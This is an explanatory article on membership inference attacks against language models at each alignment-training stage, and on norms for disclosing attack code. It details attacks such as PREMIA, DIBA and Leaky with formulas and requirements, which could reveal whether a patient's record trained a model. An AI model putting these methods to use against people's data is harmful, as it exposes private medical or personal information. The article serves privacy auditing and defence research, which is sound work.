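# Releasing membership inference attack code for alignment training: disclosure and restriction norms

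## What is a membership inference attack, and what does releasing one involve?

A membership inference attack (MIA) is a test that uses a machine-learning model's behavior to guess whether its developer trained it on a particular record, such as a medical note, a photograph or an exam question. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) brought to machine learning the older statistical problem of telling whether one person's data is in a pool when only summary figures about the pool are public. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) called such attacks by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy.

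Researchers have since built membership inference attacks for the later stages of language-model training, which shape how a model behaves. A hospital can use the code to check its own model for leaks, but a stranger can use the same code to check whether a particular patient's records were in the training data. The code's developers have to decide how much of it to publish and whether to warn anyone first.

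### One patient, one hospital

MIT's lecture notes *Data Privacy and Security* give the example of a hospital that trains a model to predict which patients will need intensive care, then posts it online for other hospitals to use. An outsider who already has one patient's record, such as an insurer, runs the record through the model and tries to work out from the output whether the hospital used that record in training.

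The insurer already knows what is in the record. A successful attack would also reveal that the patient was in the hospital's training set, and so was treated there. That may matter little for an intensive-care model. But if the hospital had trained the model only on people with HIV, the insurer would learn that the patient has HIV, even if its copy of the record contained only an age and some blood values. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, where an attacker who knows a clinical case and its annotation could learn that the case belonged to an institution's training collection.

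Membership is also only one of the things people can infer from a model. If a model learns a real link between a visible trait and a disease, its users can infer something about everyone with that trait, including people whose data the developer never had. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid this. They define the risk they care about as the extra exposure a person takes on by letting their data into the training set.

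Data extraction is a different attack, in which the attacker starts without the record and gets the model to produce it. For example, someone might get a model that a company trained on private code to output a private password. Membership inference code can be used in this more alarming attack, since a standard extraction method is to generate a lot of text and then run a membership test to pick out the passages the model has memorised.

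### The simplest attack

Training consists of adjusting a model to lower its loss on the training examples. For a language model, the loss on a text $x$ of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

which is low when the model gives high probability to each token in turn. Since training pushes this number down for members, a low loss suggests membership. The attacker picks a threshold and flags every record whose loss falls below it. Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed this in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), and found that it came surprisingly close to the accuracy of Shokri and colleagues' far more elaborate method.

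Take 100 members and 100 non-members, and suppose their losses fall like this (the numbers are invented):

| Loss on the record | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 to 2 | 30 | 30 |
| above 2 | 10 | 30 |

With the threshold at 1, the attacker flags 60 of the 100 members, a true positive rate (TPR) of 60%, and wrongly flags 40 of the 100 non-members, a false positive rate (FPR) of 40%. Raising the threshold to 2 gives a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 70%. Lowering it to 0.5 gives 10% for both, which is no better than random guessing.

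AUROC boils all the thresholds down to one number: the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. The table yields 10,000 member/non-member pairs. In 4,800 of them the member falls in a lower band, and in 2,800 the two share a band, which counts as half a win. That makes 6,200 out of 10,000, an AUROC of 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. (The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots TPR against FPR. Measuring that area gives the same 0.62.)

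The 0.62 comes from the bottom of the table, where the attack recognises non-members by their high losses. At the top, where an attacker would want to say that a person was in the training data, it can't tell members from non-members. Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in a real image classifier. The loss attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no members at all. They compare two hypothetical attacks with the same accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Only the first can hurt anyone, so they advise reporting the TPR at a very low FPR. Papers on language models now commonly report the TPR at 1% FPR alongside the AUROC.

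Even those rates make an attack look more reliable than it may be in practice, because test sets are usually half members, while members may be rare outside the laboratory. If 100 out of 10,000 candidates are members, the attacker with the threshold at 1 flags 60 members and 3,960 other people. A much better attack, which catches half the members at a 1% FPR, still flags 99 other people along with 50 members.

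The attacker needs the model's probabilities to compute a loss. Someone who has the weights (white-box access) can always get them. An interface that returns probabilities along with its text gives grey-box access, and one that returns only text gives black-box access. Usage of these terms varies. Shokri and colleagues call their setting black-box, although their attacker saw a probability for every possible answer.

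### Why a second model helps

A record can have a low loss because the developer trained on it or because it is easy to predict. Any medical language model will assign a low loss to a stock sentence about a patient resting comfortably. A note full of rare drug names will get a high loss even from a model that trained on it. The loss attack therefore classifies the stock sentence as training data and the note as unseen, and both classifications may be wrong.

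The remedy is to score the same record with a reference model, a comparison model whose training data did not include it, and take the difference:

$$\text{score}(x) = \ell_{\text{reference}}(x) - \ell_{\text{target}}(x).$$

If the stock sentence has a loss of 0.3 under both models, its score is 0. If the difficult note has a loss of 2.6 under the reference model and 1.4 under the target, its score is 1.2, and the attacker now correctly flags the note. To choose a threshold, the attacker scores records known to be non-members and finds the value that only a tolerated share of them, say 1%, score above.

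Adding a reference model can make an attack much more accurate, though the gain depends on the case. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) attacked ClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes on 46,520 patients. Using loss alone gave an AUROC of 0.66. Adding a reference model trained on published biomedical text raised the AUROC to 0.90, and raised the share of members caught at a 10% false positive rate from 15.6% to 79.2%. A general-purpose BERT worked almost as well as the reference model, with an AUROC of 0.88, so the attacker did not need hospital data to build the comparison.

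One variation in the same work shows the mechanism nicely. When the training notes had each patient's name at the front, the notes became harder to predict, and the loss attack sank to 0.56, close to guessing. The reference attack rose to 0.96, since a name the target has seen is still a surprise to the reference. (The non-members in that test carried no names, so some of the gain may come from the format and not from any particular patient.)

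The strongest versions use many comparison models. Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models", which imitate the target but have training data the attacker chose, and then trained a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' behaviour on members from their behaviour on non-members. On Texas hospital discharge records, the classifier was right over 70% of the time. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, compares models trained on the record with models trained without it. It fits a bell curve to the losses in each group and calculates how much likelier the target's loss is under the curve for models trained on the record than under the other curve. At low false positive rates, it succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found LiRA significantly less effective and less reproducible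 under realistic conditions than earlier work had suggested, so any reported success rate is best read alongside what the attacker was assumed to have.

### The stages of training, and what a record is at each

Developers train a language model in stages, and what an attacker looks for changes from one stage to the next. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe most of this in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*.

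In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and a record is a passage of that text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce written answers to prompts, and a record is a prompt with its answer. In preference training, the model learns to favour whichever of two answers to the same prompt is marked as better, and a record is the prompt with both answers.

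In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, an automatic check scores them (for example, on whether a sum is correct or a program runs), and training reinforces the ones that pass. The record is only the prompt, since the developer supplies no answer to copy. In on-policy distillation (OPD), a student model writes an answer, a teacher model makes its own prediction at every token, and training pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's. In the variant that Lu and colleagues attack, the teacher also sees a reference answer hidden from the student, and the record is the prompt together with that answer.

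"Alignment training" in the broad sense covers everything on this list after pre-training. The order is conventional, and developers vary it. *Olmo 3* (2025) went from fine-tuning to preference training to reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), had reinforcement learning before preference training. The model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) went through distillation before reinforcement learning. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. The training stage matters for the attacks because the loss attack needs a fixed text to score, which SFT provides. RLVR and OPD train on text the model generates during training, so attackers have had to find other signals for those stages.

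### What a release can contain

"Releasing the attack" can mean at least six different things, listed here from the least to the most directly usable.

1. The idea. For Lu and colleagues' attack it fits in a sentence: sample fresh answers from the model and look for tokens it rates as likelier than any reference model does.
2. Pseudocode and settings. Lu and colleagues print a ten-line algorithm and the numbers that go with it, such as eight sampled answers per record and eight reference models.
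3. Scripts, meaning code that takes a model and a file of records and returns a score for each. Carlini and colleagues put theirs in a public repository.
4. Data splits, the lists of which records went into training and which stayed out. Other teams need them to reproduce a result.
5. Trained reference models. These cost the most to rebuild, because each one means repeating the target's training on other data.
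6. Attacked checkpoints, the saved target models themselves. Anyone who has these along with the rest can rerun the whole experiment at once.

Reference models can greatly affect how well an attack works. Lu and colleagues compared one mathematics model first with its base model and then with the average of properly matched reference models. With everything else held fixed, AUROC rose from 0.513 to 0.853. Someone who has the scripts but no suitable reference models may therefore be unable to run an effective attack.

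The items are not listed in order of danger. Scripts can be used on models their writers never worked with. A checkpoint exposes only the people whose data it was trained on, so one trained on a public set of maths problems exposes nobody. Data splits are harmless for public data, but publishing a split of patient notes in identifiable form would reveal whose notes were used in training, which is what the attack tries to infer. Reference models probably pose an intermediate risk, since they suit one base model and one kind of task. But Lu and colleagues found that references built from a different mathematics dataset still gave AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88, so a published set might be of some use against another target of the same type.

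Some developers publish their training data, so membership in it is not secret. The Olmo 3 team released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every training stage. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership attacks, relies on a similar release for the earlier OLMo 2 models.

### Private, full and coordinated disclosure

*On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes three established ways of handling a newly found computer security flaw, along with the drawback of each. In private disclosure, the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw and never publishes it. Outsiders learn nothing, but nothing obliges the owner to act. In full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details at once, which forces the owner to act but gives attackers time to use the flaw before it is fixed. In coordinated disclosure,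 the finder tells the owner privately and sets a deadline, after which the flaw becomes public.

Koch and colleagues use the older name for this last practice, "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC, the oldest organisation that coordinates such reports, explains in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that it prefers "coordinated" because "responsible" turns attention to who is good and who is bad. The length of the deadline is negotiable. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The document recommends that suppliers publish a time frame and adjust it with the finder. It also warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may discover the flaw themselves.

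These terms mostly describe who is told first and when, and how much to publish is a separate choice. CERT/CC uses "limited disclosure" for announcing a flaw while withholding the working demonstration code, and notes that a coordinated process can end in either limited or full publication. In the hospital example, a research team could warn the hospital, wait until the deadline passes, and then publish the idea and the pseudocode but withhold the scripts. It is harder to say whether the hospital could do anything useful with the warning when the problem is in a trained model than when it is a software bug.

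## What can these attacks learn from alignment training?

What these attacks can learn depends mostly on how much information about each example the training method puts into the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce every token of a written answer, so an attacker can use the model's loss on that answer as evidence of membership. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model little more than a pass or a fail, so the loss on a written answer is almost useless as evidence.

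SFT is relatively easy to attack. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on competition maths problems with worked solutions. The plain loss attack had an AUROC of 0.491 before training, 0.661 after one pass through the data and 0.908 after two.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) introduces EZ-MIA, an attack that scores only the positions where a fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Even at those positions, a model that trained on the answer tends to give the correct token a higher probability. The attack needs two passes per record and no training. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 14.0% of the training records, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. Someone who downloads the code therefore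 needs little beyond the fine-tuned model and the model it started from.

An attacker who holds the weights can also retrain the target model to make the membership signal easier to detect. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward the target for reconstructing the candidate text. The attack reached an AUROC of 0.859 on maths problems that the researchers had planted in post-training, and 0.984 on models distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, where the training data is again a fixed text.

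### Preference training

The two common forms of preference training are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and in the tests so far DPO leaks far more. DPO trains the language model directly on the record's two answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In PPO, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes its own answers and is trained on the reward model's grades, so it never trains directly on the two original answers.

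Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built an attack for this kind of data and called it PREMIA. It compares how far training raised the preferred answer with how far it raised the rejected one. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the attacker first computes a ratio,

$$\rho(y) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)},$$

and then takes the difference between the two answers:

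$$\Delta\rho = \rho(y_{\text{preferred}}) - \rho(y_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose training made the preferred answer three times as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The difference between these ratios is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. For a pair the model never trained on, the ratios might be 1.2 and 1.1, a difference of 0.1. If the model has only become better at answering this type of question, both ratios rise, and the subtraction removes some of the shared increase.

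The attacker needs both answers, the target's probabilities for them, and a reference model. The best reference is usually the SFT model that preference training started from, but a similar model can also work. When Feng and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter Open-llama using its 3-billion-parameter sibling as the reference, AUROC on whole records was 0.882, compared with 0.907 using the proper reference.

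They tested two datasets. In the Stack Exchange data, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more votes. In the IMDB data, the preferred film review is the more positive one. These are the AUROCs for whole records:

| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
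| Open-llama 7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

The attack works better when it uses the whole record. For Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange, it scored 0.93 using both the preferred and rejected answers, compared with 0.80 using only the preferred answer and 0.76 using only the rejected one. Older general-purpose attacks on the single answers scored no higher than 0.63.

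Mistral-7B could tell preferred from rejected IMDB reviews with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the data, so it had little left to learn from any single pair. This plausibly explains the low IMDB figures. The smaller GPT-2 models leaked more on that task.

Feng and colleagues also argue theoretically that DPO leaks more than PPO because it fits the collected pairs more closely, which makes membership easier to infer. Their analysis also predicts more leakage from smaller datasets. It rests on strong simplifying assumptions, so the table is the better evidence. PPO's greater privacy did not come with lower quality in their Stack Exchange test, where the PPO version of Mistral-7B had a higher average reward-model score (−0.77) than the DPO version (−1.04).

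These results have two limitations. The PPO figures are for the language model, but the reward model is trained on the preference pairs, so publishing it could still expose them. Feng and colleagues also measure success by AUROC, which does not measure how many members an attacker could identify with very few false positives.

Developers who want to keep DPO can add differential privacy, which adds noise during training to mathematically limit how much any one record can affect the result. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds calibrated randomness to DPO and reports performance comparable to ordinary DPO, with a formal privacy guarantee for the preference in each record. It leaves protecting a person who contributed many records to future work. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead generates artificial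 preference data. Its method sorts the private records into clusters and fits a small linear model to each, adding noise at every step that uses the private data.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In RLVR, the model trains on a new batch of answers that it writes each time a prompt comes up, so an attacker who measures the loss on a textbook solution is scoring text that training never used.

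Dai and colleagues ran RLVR on the same model and data as their SFT test. They mixed 64 members into 640 training prompts and held back 64 others. After about as much exposure as two passes of SFT, the loss attack had an AUROC of 0.494, compared with 0.908 for SFT. The loss on the worked solutions rose by 0.56 nats (the natural-log unit of the loss), but it rose almost equally for members and non-members. The gap between them was less than 0.01, whereas it had been 0.16 after SFT.

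The model's solve rates showed a faint sign of membership. Before training, it solved 14.1% of members and 13.2% of non-members, on average. After training, it solved 17.0% and 8.8%. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9. This is weak evidence because each group had only 64 problems, the interval is wide, and more of the growth came from non-members getting worse than from members getting better.

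DIBA (Divergence-in-Behavior Auditing), the attack by Liu and colleagues, measures this kind of change in behaviour. The attacker needs the released model's token probabilities, the checkpoint from just before RLVR, and a program that can check answers. For each candidate prompt, the attacker samples eight answers from each model and computes two kinds of signal.

The first is the change in task success. If two of the earlier checkpoint's eight answers pass and seven of the released model's eight do, the scores are 0.25 and 0.875.

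The second is drift from the earlier checkpoint. At each token of the released model's answers, let $r$ be the earlier checkpoint's probability divided by the released model's. The drift at that token is

$$d = r - \log r - 1,$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the released model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the earlier one gave it 0.4, then $r$ is 0.5 and the drift is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. The attacker averages this over all the tokens and answers, and adds two related measures of how much more confident the released model has become in its own text. A small classifier, trained on prompts whose membership the attacker already knows, turns all of these numbers into one score.

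Task success is the best signal for ranking prompts overall, but by itself it identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Most of the confident identifications come from the drift measures.

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using two RLVR algorithms called GRPO and DAPO. AUROC ranged from 0.713 to 0.835. The best of 13 variants of older attacks reached 0.645, even when Liu and colleagues let some of them score answers the model had written itself. At an FPR of 0.1%, DIBA caught between 7.3% and 15.4% of members. (The test set had only 508 prompts, so a single false accusation would already exceed 0.1%. The figure really means members caught with no false accusations at all, which is a noisy thing to measure.)

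The averages hide a large difference between prompts:

| AUROC by type of prompt | GRPO, 3B | DAPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved, before and after | 0.551 | 0.518 | 0.525 | 0.485 |
| Never solved, before or after | 0.687 | 0.559 | 0.661 | 0.528 |
| All other prompts | 0.765 | 0.912 | 0.877 | 0.937 |

The failure on prompts the base model had already solved follows from how GRPO weights answers. An answer's weight is its reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. DAPO drops such prompts from the batch. A prompt can therefore be in the training set and have almost no effect on the model.

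About a quarter of the test prompts were of this kind for the smaller model and more than a third for the larger one. The share would presumably rise with stronger base models. Easy prompts also cause most of the false positives, because the model gets better at them as it improves generally, which makes them look like members.

The reported scores are for an attacker who already has labelled examples from the same source as the training data. Someone auditing a stranger's model would have to build the classifier on other models and other data. Liu and colleagues found that a classifier built on one model size worked reasonably well on the other size if the algorithm was the same. Results were much worse across algorithms (GRPO and DAPO), especially at low false positive rates. A classifier trained on data with faint signals worked adequately on data with strong signals, but the reverse worked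 poorly. Liu and colleagues trained only one model for that comparison and call it exploratory.

The amount of training also matters. These models were trained for 60 passes over the data, and DIBA performed close to chance early on. Dai and colleagues tested after the equivalent of one or two passes, so the two studies are compatible. It is not yet known whether DIBA would find much in a model that saw each prompt only a few times, and the answer matters to anyone worried about releasing the code.

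Liu and colleagues also tried to hide the signal. Adding noise to the model's outputs helped only modestly. A stronger penalty for drifting from the earlier checkpoint did little in most cases, and where it did help, the model had more or less stopped learning. Having another language model paraphrase the answers, while keeping the final result the same, worked much better:

| Target | AUROC, original text | AUROC, paraphrased text |
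|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 3B | 0.712 | 0.545 |
| DAPO, 3B | 0.834 | 0.668 |
| GRPO, 7B | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| DAPO, 7B | 0.818 | 0.658 |

Paraphrasing is useful to a company that sells access to a model and controls what text comes out, but it doesn't protect a model whose weights are public, because the attacker can skip it. Attackers who see only text have a harder time even without paraphrasing. When Liu and colleagues used substitute models to estimate the missing probabilities, the results were mixed. With GRPO-trained substitutes, the attack caught fewer than 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

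The signal also appears outside written maths problems, with an AUROC of about 0.71 for instruction following, 0.70 for tool use, and 0.69 to 0.73 for geometry problems with images. It requires a task with a checkable answer. Liu and colleagues left out code because RLVR training on it was too unstable.

### On-policy distillation

In the variant of on-policy distillation (OPD) that Lu and colleagues attack, the teacher's token-by-token predictions can give the student far more information about the hidden reference answer than a pass or fail result could. But the student never gets a fixed text to copy, so the loss on the reference answer stays close to useless for inferring membership, with AUROCs between 0.502 and 0.559 across their 15 targets.

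Their own attack, Leaky, has three steps.

1. The attacker gives the target the prompt and the reference answer and has it write eight fresh answers.
2. For every token in those answers, the attacker looks up the log-probability under the target and under eight reference models, which had the same kind of training without the candidate record. The models see the prompt and the preceding text at this point, but not the reference answer. The gap is the target's log-probability minus the highest of the eight.
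3. The attacker averages the gaps over each answer, counting positive gaps in full and negative gaps at 4% of their size, and then averages the eight results.

In symbols, with $d_t$ for the gap at token $t$ and $L$ for the number of tokens, the score of one answer is

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(\max(d_t, 0) - 0.04\,\max(-d_t, 0)\Big).$$

A positive gap means the target finds a token likelier than every reference model does. If the target gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the most confident reference gives it 0.18, the gap is log(0.60/0.18), or about 1.2. Here are two invented answers of five tokens each:

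| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Plain average | Leaky score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | −0.5 | +1.2 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.26 | 0.22 |
| Non-member | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.18 | 0.012 |

For the member, the positive gaps add up to 1.2 and the negative ones to 2.5, so the score is (1.2 − 0.04 × 2.5)/5 = 0.22. For the non-member, it is (0.1 − 0.04 × 1.0)/5 = 0.012. The plain average puts the two in the wrong order because the member's negative gaps outweigh the gap on the one token that suggests membership. In one of the real experiments, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap.

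The 4% corrects for leads that occur by chance. None of the nine models trained on a non-member record, but the target will still sometimes beat the other eight, and by a wider margin when the models disagree more. If the nine log-probabilities behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the average chance lead is 0.061 standard deviations and the average shortfall is 1.485. Their ratio is 0.041, so subtracting about 4% of the shortfalls cancels the expected lead. This correction raised mean AUROC from 0.843 to 0.875.

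Lu and colleagues trained five student models on each of three subjects: mathematics, medical exam questions and programming. The Leaky attack had the highest AUROC on all 15 targets, with a mean of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each target. Leaky's true positive rate (TPR) at 1% FPR ranged from 21% to 74% and was highest on a medical target.

Most of that improvement comes from scoring fresh answers. When Lu and colleagues gave the strongest older attack the same eight answers and the same reference models, its mean AUROC was 0.826. Someone who had read only the idea could therefore reproduce much of the attack with existing tools.

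DIBA does badly here, with AUROCs between 0.472 and 0.623, probably because it compares the target with the checkpoint before training. Its drift signal therefore includes everything the student learned from all the other records. Leaky compares the target with reference models that learned from similar records, which removes most of that shared change. DIBA also lost its task-success signal in the programming tests, where Lu and colleagues set those features to zero. EZ-MIA, which was very effective on SFT, was also close to guessing on OPD, so a script for one training method evidently can't be relied on to work for others.

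Leaky requires a lot from the attacker. The main version needs the target's token probabilities, the model the student started from, the teacher, the training settings and data similar to the training set. The attacker must then repeat the distillation eight times to produce reference models. With a single reference model, the AUROC ranges from 0.612 to 0.910 depending on the target, and using eight raises it by 0.15 on average. If similar data is hard to find, the attacker can generate it with a language model. Attacks using such synthetic data were effective in mathematics and medicine but weaker in programming.

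Hiding the probabilities does not stop the attack. In the text-only version, the attacker submits the prompt with part of a candidate answer, asks for the next token, and checks whether it matches the next token in that answer. A match counts as evidence of membership when no reference model would have produced that token. This version achieves an AUROC of 0.660 to 0.854 and a TPR of 8% to 41% at 1% FPR. It requires about 4,000 to 8,200 scoring queries per candidate on average, and an interface that will continue a partly written answer from any point. A provider could plausibly notice that many queries or refuse to continue partly written answers.

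Training time matters here, as it did for RLVR. The mathematics student models had only 512 training problems and trained on each about eight times. In a separate run, AUROC rose from 0.726 at step 25 to 0.877 at step 100. When the teacher was a frozen copy of the student, AUROC was lower but still rose, from 0.594 to 0.699.

### What a defence costs

Lu and colleagues tried two defences on their smallest Qwen3 student. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and keeps the rest of the model fixed. DP-LoRA also applies differential privacy, which limits each record's influence on every update and adds noise. The gains below are percentage points over the untrained student on a standard test in each subject.

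| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DP-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: AUROC | 0.916 | 0.646 | 0.490 |
| Mathematics: gain | +5.00 | +2.50 | +1.67 |
| Medicine: AUROC | 0.967 | 0.787 | 0.504 |
| Medicine: gain | +3.98 | +2.46 | +0.04 |
| Programming: AUROC | 0.847 | 0.659 | 0.510 |
| Programming: gain | +0.57 | +0.14 | +0.07 |

DP-LoRA reduces the attack to the level of random guessing, but in medicine it also removes nearly all of the student's gain. The mathematics result looks better, but the medical result deserves more weight because its test has 1,273 questions. The mathematics test has 30 questions with eight attempts each, so a gain of 1.67 points is four extra correct answers out of 240.

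The formal guarantee is also looser than the AUROCs suggest. Lu and colleagues used a privacy budget, ε, of about 8. Apart from a small allowance for failure, that lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^8$, or nearly 3,000. Leaky comes nowhere near that limit, and changing its settings did not help, but a better attack might get closer.

### Models that were not built for the experiment

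The results for PREMIA, DIBA and Leaky all come from models that the researchers trained themselves, with known members and often many passes over a small dataset. Tests on openly documented models give lower scores. *OLMo-Detect* uses the real training data of OLMo 2, including its SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, and matches members to non-members so closely that a classifier looking only at the wording gets an AUROC of 0.50. One of the best of the benchmark's 18 attacks, which simply divides the loss by the text's compressed size, averaged an AUROC of 0.67 on the data from those three stages.

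Attack results depend heavily on how well the two groups are matched. When the researchers deliberately let the groups differ, AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a careless test set can make an attack look excellent or hopeless. They also found curated maths problems much easier to detect than other data, so the many laboratory results that come from maths may not carry over to other data. The benchmark's attacks are general-purpose, and it doesn't show how PREMIA, DIBA or Leaky would perform on the same records.

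Access to a model's internals does not necessarily help. Dai and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Tulu 3, another model with published post-training data. On two parts of that data, the best AUROCs were 0.553 and 0.605.

### Leaks of data from earlier stages

Alignment training can also expose records that were never in the alignment data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) ran RLVR on three models that had memorised email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the company's messages. The training used 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses or other personal data.

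Before and after the training, they asked the models for the addresses of 200 named employees, leaving out any address one could guess from the name. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31 of them before and 74 after, a rise in recall from 0.155 to 0.370. Recall also rose in the other two models, from 0.005 to 0.050 and from 0.050 to 0.135. These gains don't seem to come from lucky guesses, since in the training run they plot, recall of 100 made-up addresses stayed at zero throughout. When they asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to list addresses it knew, 82% of its output was genuine both before and after. It also refused just as often as before, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change.

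This is data extraction, not membership inference, and the addresses come from pre-training. A membership test on the 1,052 questions would have found no personal data, so a clean result on the alignment data does not show that the model leaks none. The evidence is still narrow. It covers one corpus and one kind of personal data, and it uses the checkpoint with the highest recall for each model, which somewhat overstates the effect.

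## What harm could the code do, and who else needs it?

Researchers measure laboratory success rates by assuming the attacker already has everything the attack requires. Someone who downloads the code still has to find a record worth testing, get the right kind of access to the model and, for the strongest attacks, train comparison models. The harm also depends on how reliable the result is, which varies greatly with the group of people being tested.

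### What the attacker needs besides the code

The candidate record is usually the hardest thing for an attacker to get, and releasing code doesn't supply it. An insurer, a former employee or the buyer of a stolen database might have a patient's notes, but most people who download the code won't. An attacker using Leaky, which attacks on-policy distillation (OPD), may not need the whole record. On one mathematics target, Lu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.916 when they gave the target the reference answer and 0.880 when they didn't.

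An attacker's access depends on what the model's owner has published. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who downloads a fine-tuned model from Hugging Face, an online library of models. The model's information page normally names the base model, so the attacker can download that too and use it as the reference. The attack then runs on the attacker's computer, where the owner can't limit or log the queries.

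A company that only sells access to its model is better protected. Ran and colleagues point out that services such as OpenAI's do not return the internal values that many attacks use. The text-only version of Leaky works without them but needs thousands of queries, and attacks on robot models may not need them either. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They compared the movements that OpenVLA, one such model, produced with those in a candidate demonstration. On average, this caught about 71% of members at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), without access to probabilities. The attacker still needs the original demonstration, which might show a household routine or the care of a patient.

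Similar data is easier to find, and a language model can generate it. The attack still worked, though less well, when Lu and colleagues built Leaky's reference models from a different public mathematics collection. The share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate fell from between 21% and 58% to between 12% and 36%, depending on the target.

The attacks differ greatly in how much computation they require. EZ-MIA, the attack on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), requires no extra training, and Ilić and colleagues could fine-tune and test each of their models within an hour on a single graphics processor. Leaky requires eight more rounds of distillation.

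Published code mainly saves an attacker the programming and the trial and error. The release for DIBA, the attack on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is fairly typical. Liu and colleagues provide the attack scripts, the lists of members and non-members, and extra datasets for testing whether the attack transfers. They left out the trained models because of their size and supplied a training script instead. These materials help someone repeat the experiment, but an attacker trying to learn whether a particular patient's record was used in training would still need that record and a model that might have trained on it.

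### How far an attacker can trust a match

Suppose the attacker has all of this, and the test flags a record. How far to trust the match depends on how rare members are among the candidates, and Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, argued that researchers should measure attacks accordingly. If $\pi$ is the share of candidates who are members, the share of flagged records that are members is

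$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the true positive rate. The table applies this to Leaky's best and worst results, and to EZ-MIA on a small model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

| Attack result | Half of candidates are members | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, best target: 74% caught at 1% FPR | 99% | 43% | 7% |
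| Leaky, worst target: 21% caught at 1% FPR | 95% | 17% | 2% |
| EZ-MIA: 66% caught at 1% FPR | 99% | 40% | 6% |
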